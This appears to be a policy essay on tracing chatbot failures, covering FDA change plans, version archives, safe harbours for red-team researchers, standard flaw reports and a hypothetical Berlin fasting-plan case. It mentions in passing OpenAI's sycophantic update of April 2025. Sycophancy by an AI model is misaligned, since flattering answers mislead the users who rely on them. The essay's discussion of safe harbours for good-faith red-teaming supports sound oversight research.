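American regulators already have a way to let AI products change quickly within agreed limits. The maker of a medical device often needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an optional alternative for devices that use AI. When the maker applies to sell the device, it also submits a plan with three parts:

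- the changes it expects to make
- the methods and performance standards it will apply to each change
- the benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will reduce the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce a listed change without another application if it follows the agreed methods and the device meets the standards. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply and may require a new application. Healthcare Dive reports that makers should also say whether a change will be the same on every device or vary between clinics or patients. A chatbot regulator could ask a similar question about regional releases and A/B tests.

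A chatbot provider's plan might cover changes to its filter for dieting questions. The provider could commit to testing each change on 500 questions in five languages and releasing it only if the rate of dangerous answers stayed below a set limit. If the tests were automatic, a fix could go out within the hour, and nobody would have to argue afterwards about whether the change was "substantial".

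The comparison with medical devices is limited because the FDA can assess how well a device serves its defined purpose, while nobody can list everything that people will ask a chatbot. A change plan based on OpenAI's own tests would have allowed the sycophantic update of April 2025.

Device makers also have a reason to want a plan, because it saves them from applying again. Chatbot providers generally don't need permission to change their products, so a voluntary plan would offer them little. Device makers record each change in their own quality records. Plans include labelling or certain notification requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, but an outsider checking an old failure would still need a public log.

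### Fixed versions for researchers and access to retired ones

Michaelov and colleagues argue that a provider of closed models could make research on them more reliable by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time and giving assurances that outsiders can trust. They know of no provider that does all this.

If researchers could repeat a test on a fixed version of the whole chat app, including its prompt and filters, they could rule out a change in the system as the reason for a different result. They would still have to consider chance, a difference in method or an error in the original report. The result would also describe the fixed version, which the public might no longer be using.

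A version that is kept unchanged also keeps its security holes. A provider that has just closed a way around its filters should not have to keep the old version available to everyone. It could update the public app at once and let only approved researchers use the old configuration, with the most dangerous subjects still blocked.

Access to retired versions would help when someone reports a failure after the provider has replaced the system. Storing the weights is fairly cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Running the model is much more expensive because it needs many specialised chips and software that still works with them. A rule could require providers to archive every configuration but to run an old one only for a serious complaint or during a few scheduled weeks a year.

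Software developers know the risk of relying on something its owner can withdraw. In 2016, Ristea and Mavroudis recount, the removal of a small package called left-pad from a public registry broke the builds of thousands of other programs. Developers can guard against this by keeping their own copies of the packages they use, but researchers can't copy a closed model, so they depend on the provider's archive. Even a complete archive of models would not restore the web pages a chatbot found during the original conversation, unless the provider had saved them with it.

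### Permission to test

Codes and archives are of little use to outsiders who fear losing their accounts if they test a chatbot. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked providers to make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a provider would not sue people who test its system in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and avoid harming users. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI widened its own safe harbour to include academic research on model safety.

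An attacker could pretend to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on how people behave, so anyone who misuses the results can still face legal action. This answer is good for the legal promise but weaker for the technical one, because an attacker may have got what they wanted before anyone reviews the account. Longpre and colleagues also suggest letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance, which would reduce that risk and limit the provider's power to exclude its critics.

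Neither promise protects anyone from criminal law. Retesting whether Grok generates sexualised images of children could still be a crime, and only governments can make such testing legal.

Under the usual reporting rules, researchers keep a flaw confidential for about 90 days so that the company can fix it. This works well for ordinary software, because others can install the old version later, but a chatbot's old version may be gone before anyone can check the flaw independently. At the rate in Vasilyev's study, very roughly one change every 40 days, only about one chatbot in ten would go 90 days unchanged. The provider should therefore have to preserve the configuration while the researcher stays silent.

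Abraham and Bucknall propose a narrower safe harbour that regulators would create for public-interest benchmarking. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. But a newspaper that sells subscriptions might fail the commercial test. A provider that learned of a test in advance could also recognise the accounts and treat them differently, so testers should be able to notify it after collecting their answers. The protection should also cover the use of many accounts, because a tester needs about 59 to reach an arm with 5% of accounts, and a provider could easily mistake one person's 59 accounts for abuse.

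### Reports that a provider can trace

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, nine of them from AI developers. The developers said that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, the version, the location and whether the user came through the website, the API or another company's product. Most of the reporting forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. At least on this point, providers and outside checkers want the same information.

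The researchers built a standard form that can send one report to several developers and public databases. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required. One optional field is a session identifier, which helps the developer find the conversation in its logs. Some developers wanted an automatically generated link, which would be easier for users than copying an identifier by hand.

But a form can only collect what the user can see. The sample report published with FLARE-AI gives the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", which is not a dated snapshot, and lists ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's Playground together as the affected system. If every answer carried a version code, the form could fill in the version automatically.

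The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public record of software security flaws, is a good model for the public part of such a report. It gives each flaw a number and lists the affected versions. A similar record for a chatbot might list prompt P31b in Germany from 8 to 11 March.

The analogy with software flaws is imperfect. The record of a chatbot failure needs a failure rate and the number of tries, because a chatbot may give a dangerous plan in only 30% of conversations, whereas a software flaw is usually either present in a version or absent. Users of faulty software can install a newer version, but chatbot users generally have to wait for the provider to fix the fault. The record would still help people checking a reported failure and testers making sure an old fault has not returned.

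The most demanding rule would require a provider to check a serious report against its own logs. Within two weeks, for example, the provider would have to state whether it had found the conversation, which configuration produced the response, how many accounts used that configuration, and how often the fault appeared when it repeated the prompt. This would settle whether a screenshot was genuine and which system produced the response it showed. Outsiders would still have to rely on the provider's account unless an auditor could inspect the records.

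Such a duty would have to respect privacy. Submitting a link to the conversation can serve as the user's permission for engineers to read it. If the provider has already deleted the log, it should say so instead of replying that it could not reproduce the answer.

Security researchers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a reporting system. Providers could group similar reports, and the law could limit the duty to cases of serious harm. It could also require small companies to look up the conversation but not to repeat the prompt hundreds of times.

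### One answer in Berlin, with and without a rule

Suppose that a provider tests a new system prompt on 2% of its German accounts from Monday 8 to Thursday 11 March 2027. The prompt is meant to shorten answers, but it sometimes makes the model leave out medical warnings. On Tuesday evening, the woman in Berlin asks for a ten-day fasting plan and gets one without a warning. She publishes a screenshot on Friday.

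Under present practice, a newspaper asks 60 German volunteers to try her prompt five times each on Saturday. All 300 answers are safe, because the test is over and everyone has the old system prompt. Even on Tuesday, there would have been only a 70% chance that at least one of the 60 accounts was in the test. On Monday, the provider truthfully announces that it could not reproduce the answer. Its staff may never connect the complaint with the experiment, especially if users liked the shorter answers. Many readers will conclude that she forged the screenshot.

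A minimal rule could require codes on answers, a dated log, an explanation of each experiment after it ends, and a check of the provider's logs after a serious report. It would also have to make the provider keep old system prompts and filters long enough to repeat a test.

Under that rule, the woman's saved answer shows M5, P31b and F12, and the volunteers' answers show M5, P31a and F12. On Saturday, the newspaper can already report that the volunteers had the same model and filter but a different system prompt, so their 300 safe answers are weak evidence against her account.

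By 26 March, two weeks after she published the plan, the provider has found the conversation through the link she submitted and sent her question 100 times with each system prompt. Suppose it gets 31 dangerous plans with P31b and one with P31a. That is strong evidence that the new prompt made the fault more common, and the provider can cancel the prompt's release to everyone. If it has 20 million German accounts, about 400,000 of them had the new prompt. The provider can look for other people who received a dangerous plan and warn them.

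Even then, nobody could be certain that this woman would have received a safe plan without the experiment, because the old system prompt also produced one dangerous plan. If the repeated tests left out her memories, the real failure rate for her account might have been higher or lower than the tests showed.

The minimal rule would do worse if the cause had been a hidden bug on some of the servers, like those that affected Claude in August 2025. The woman and the volunteers would then have seen identical codes, and the newspaper would have had more reason than it has today to doubt a true report. The provider could correct that mistake only if its logs also recorded which server produced her answer.
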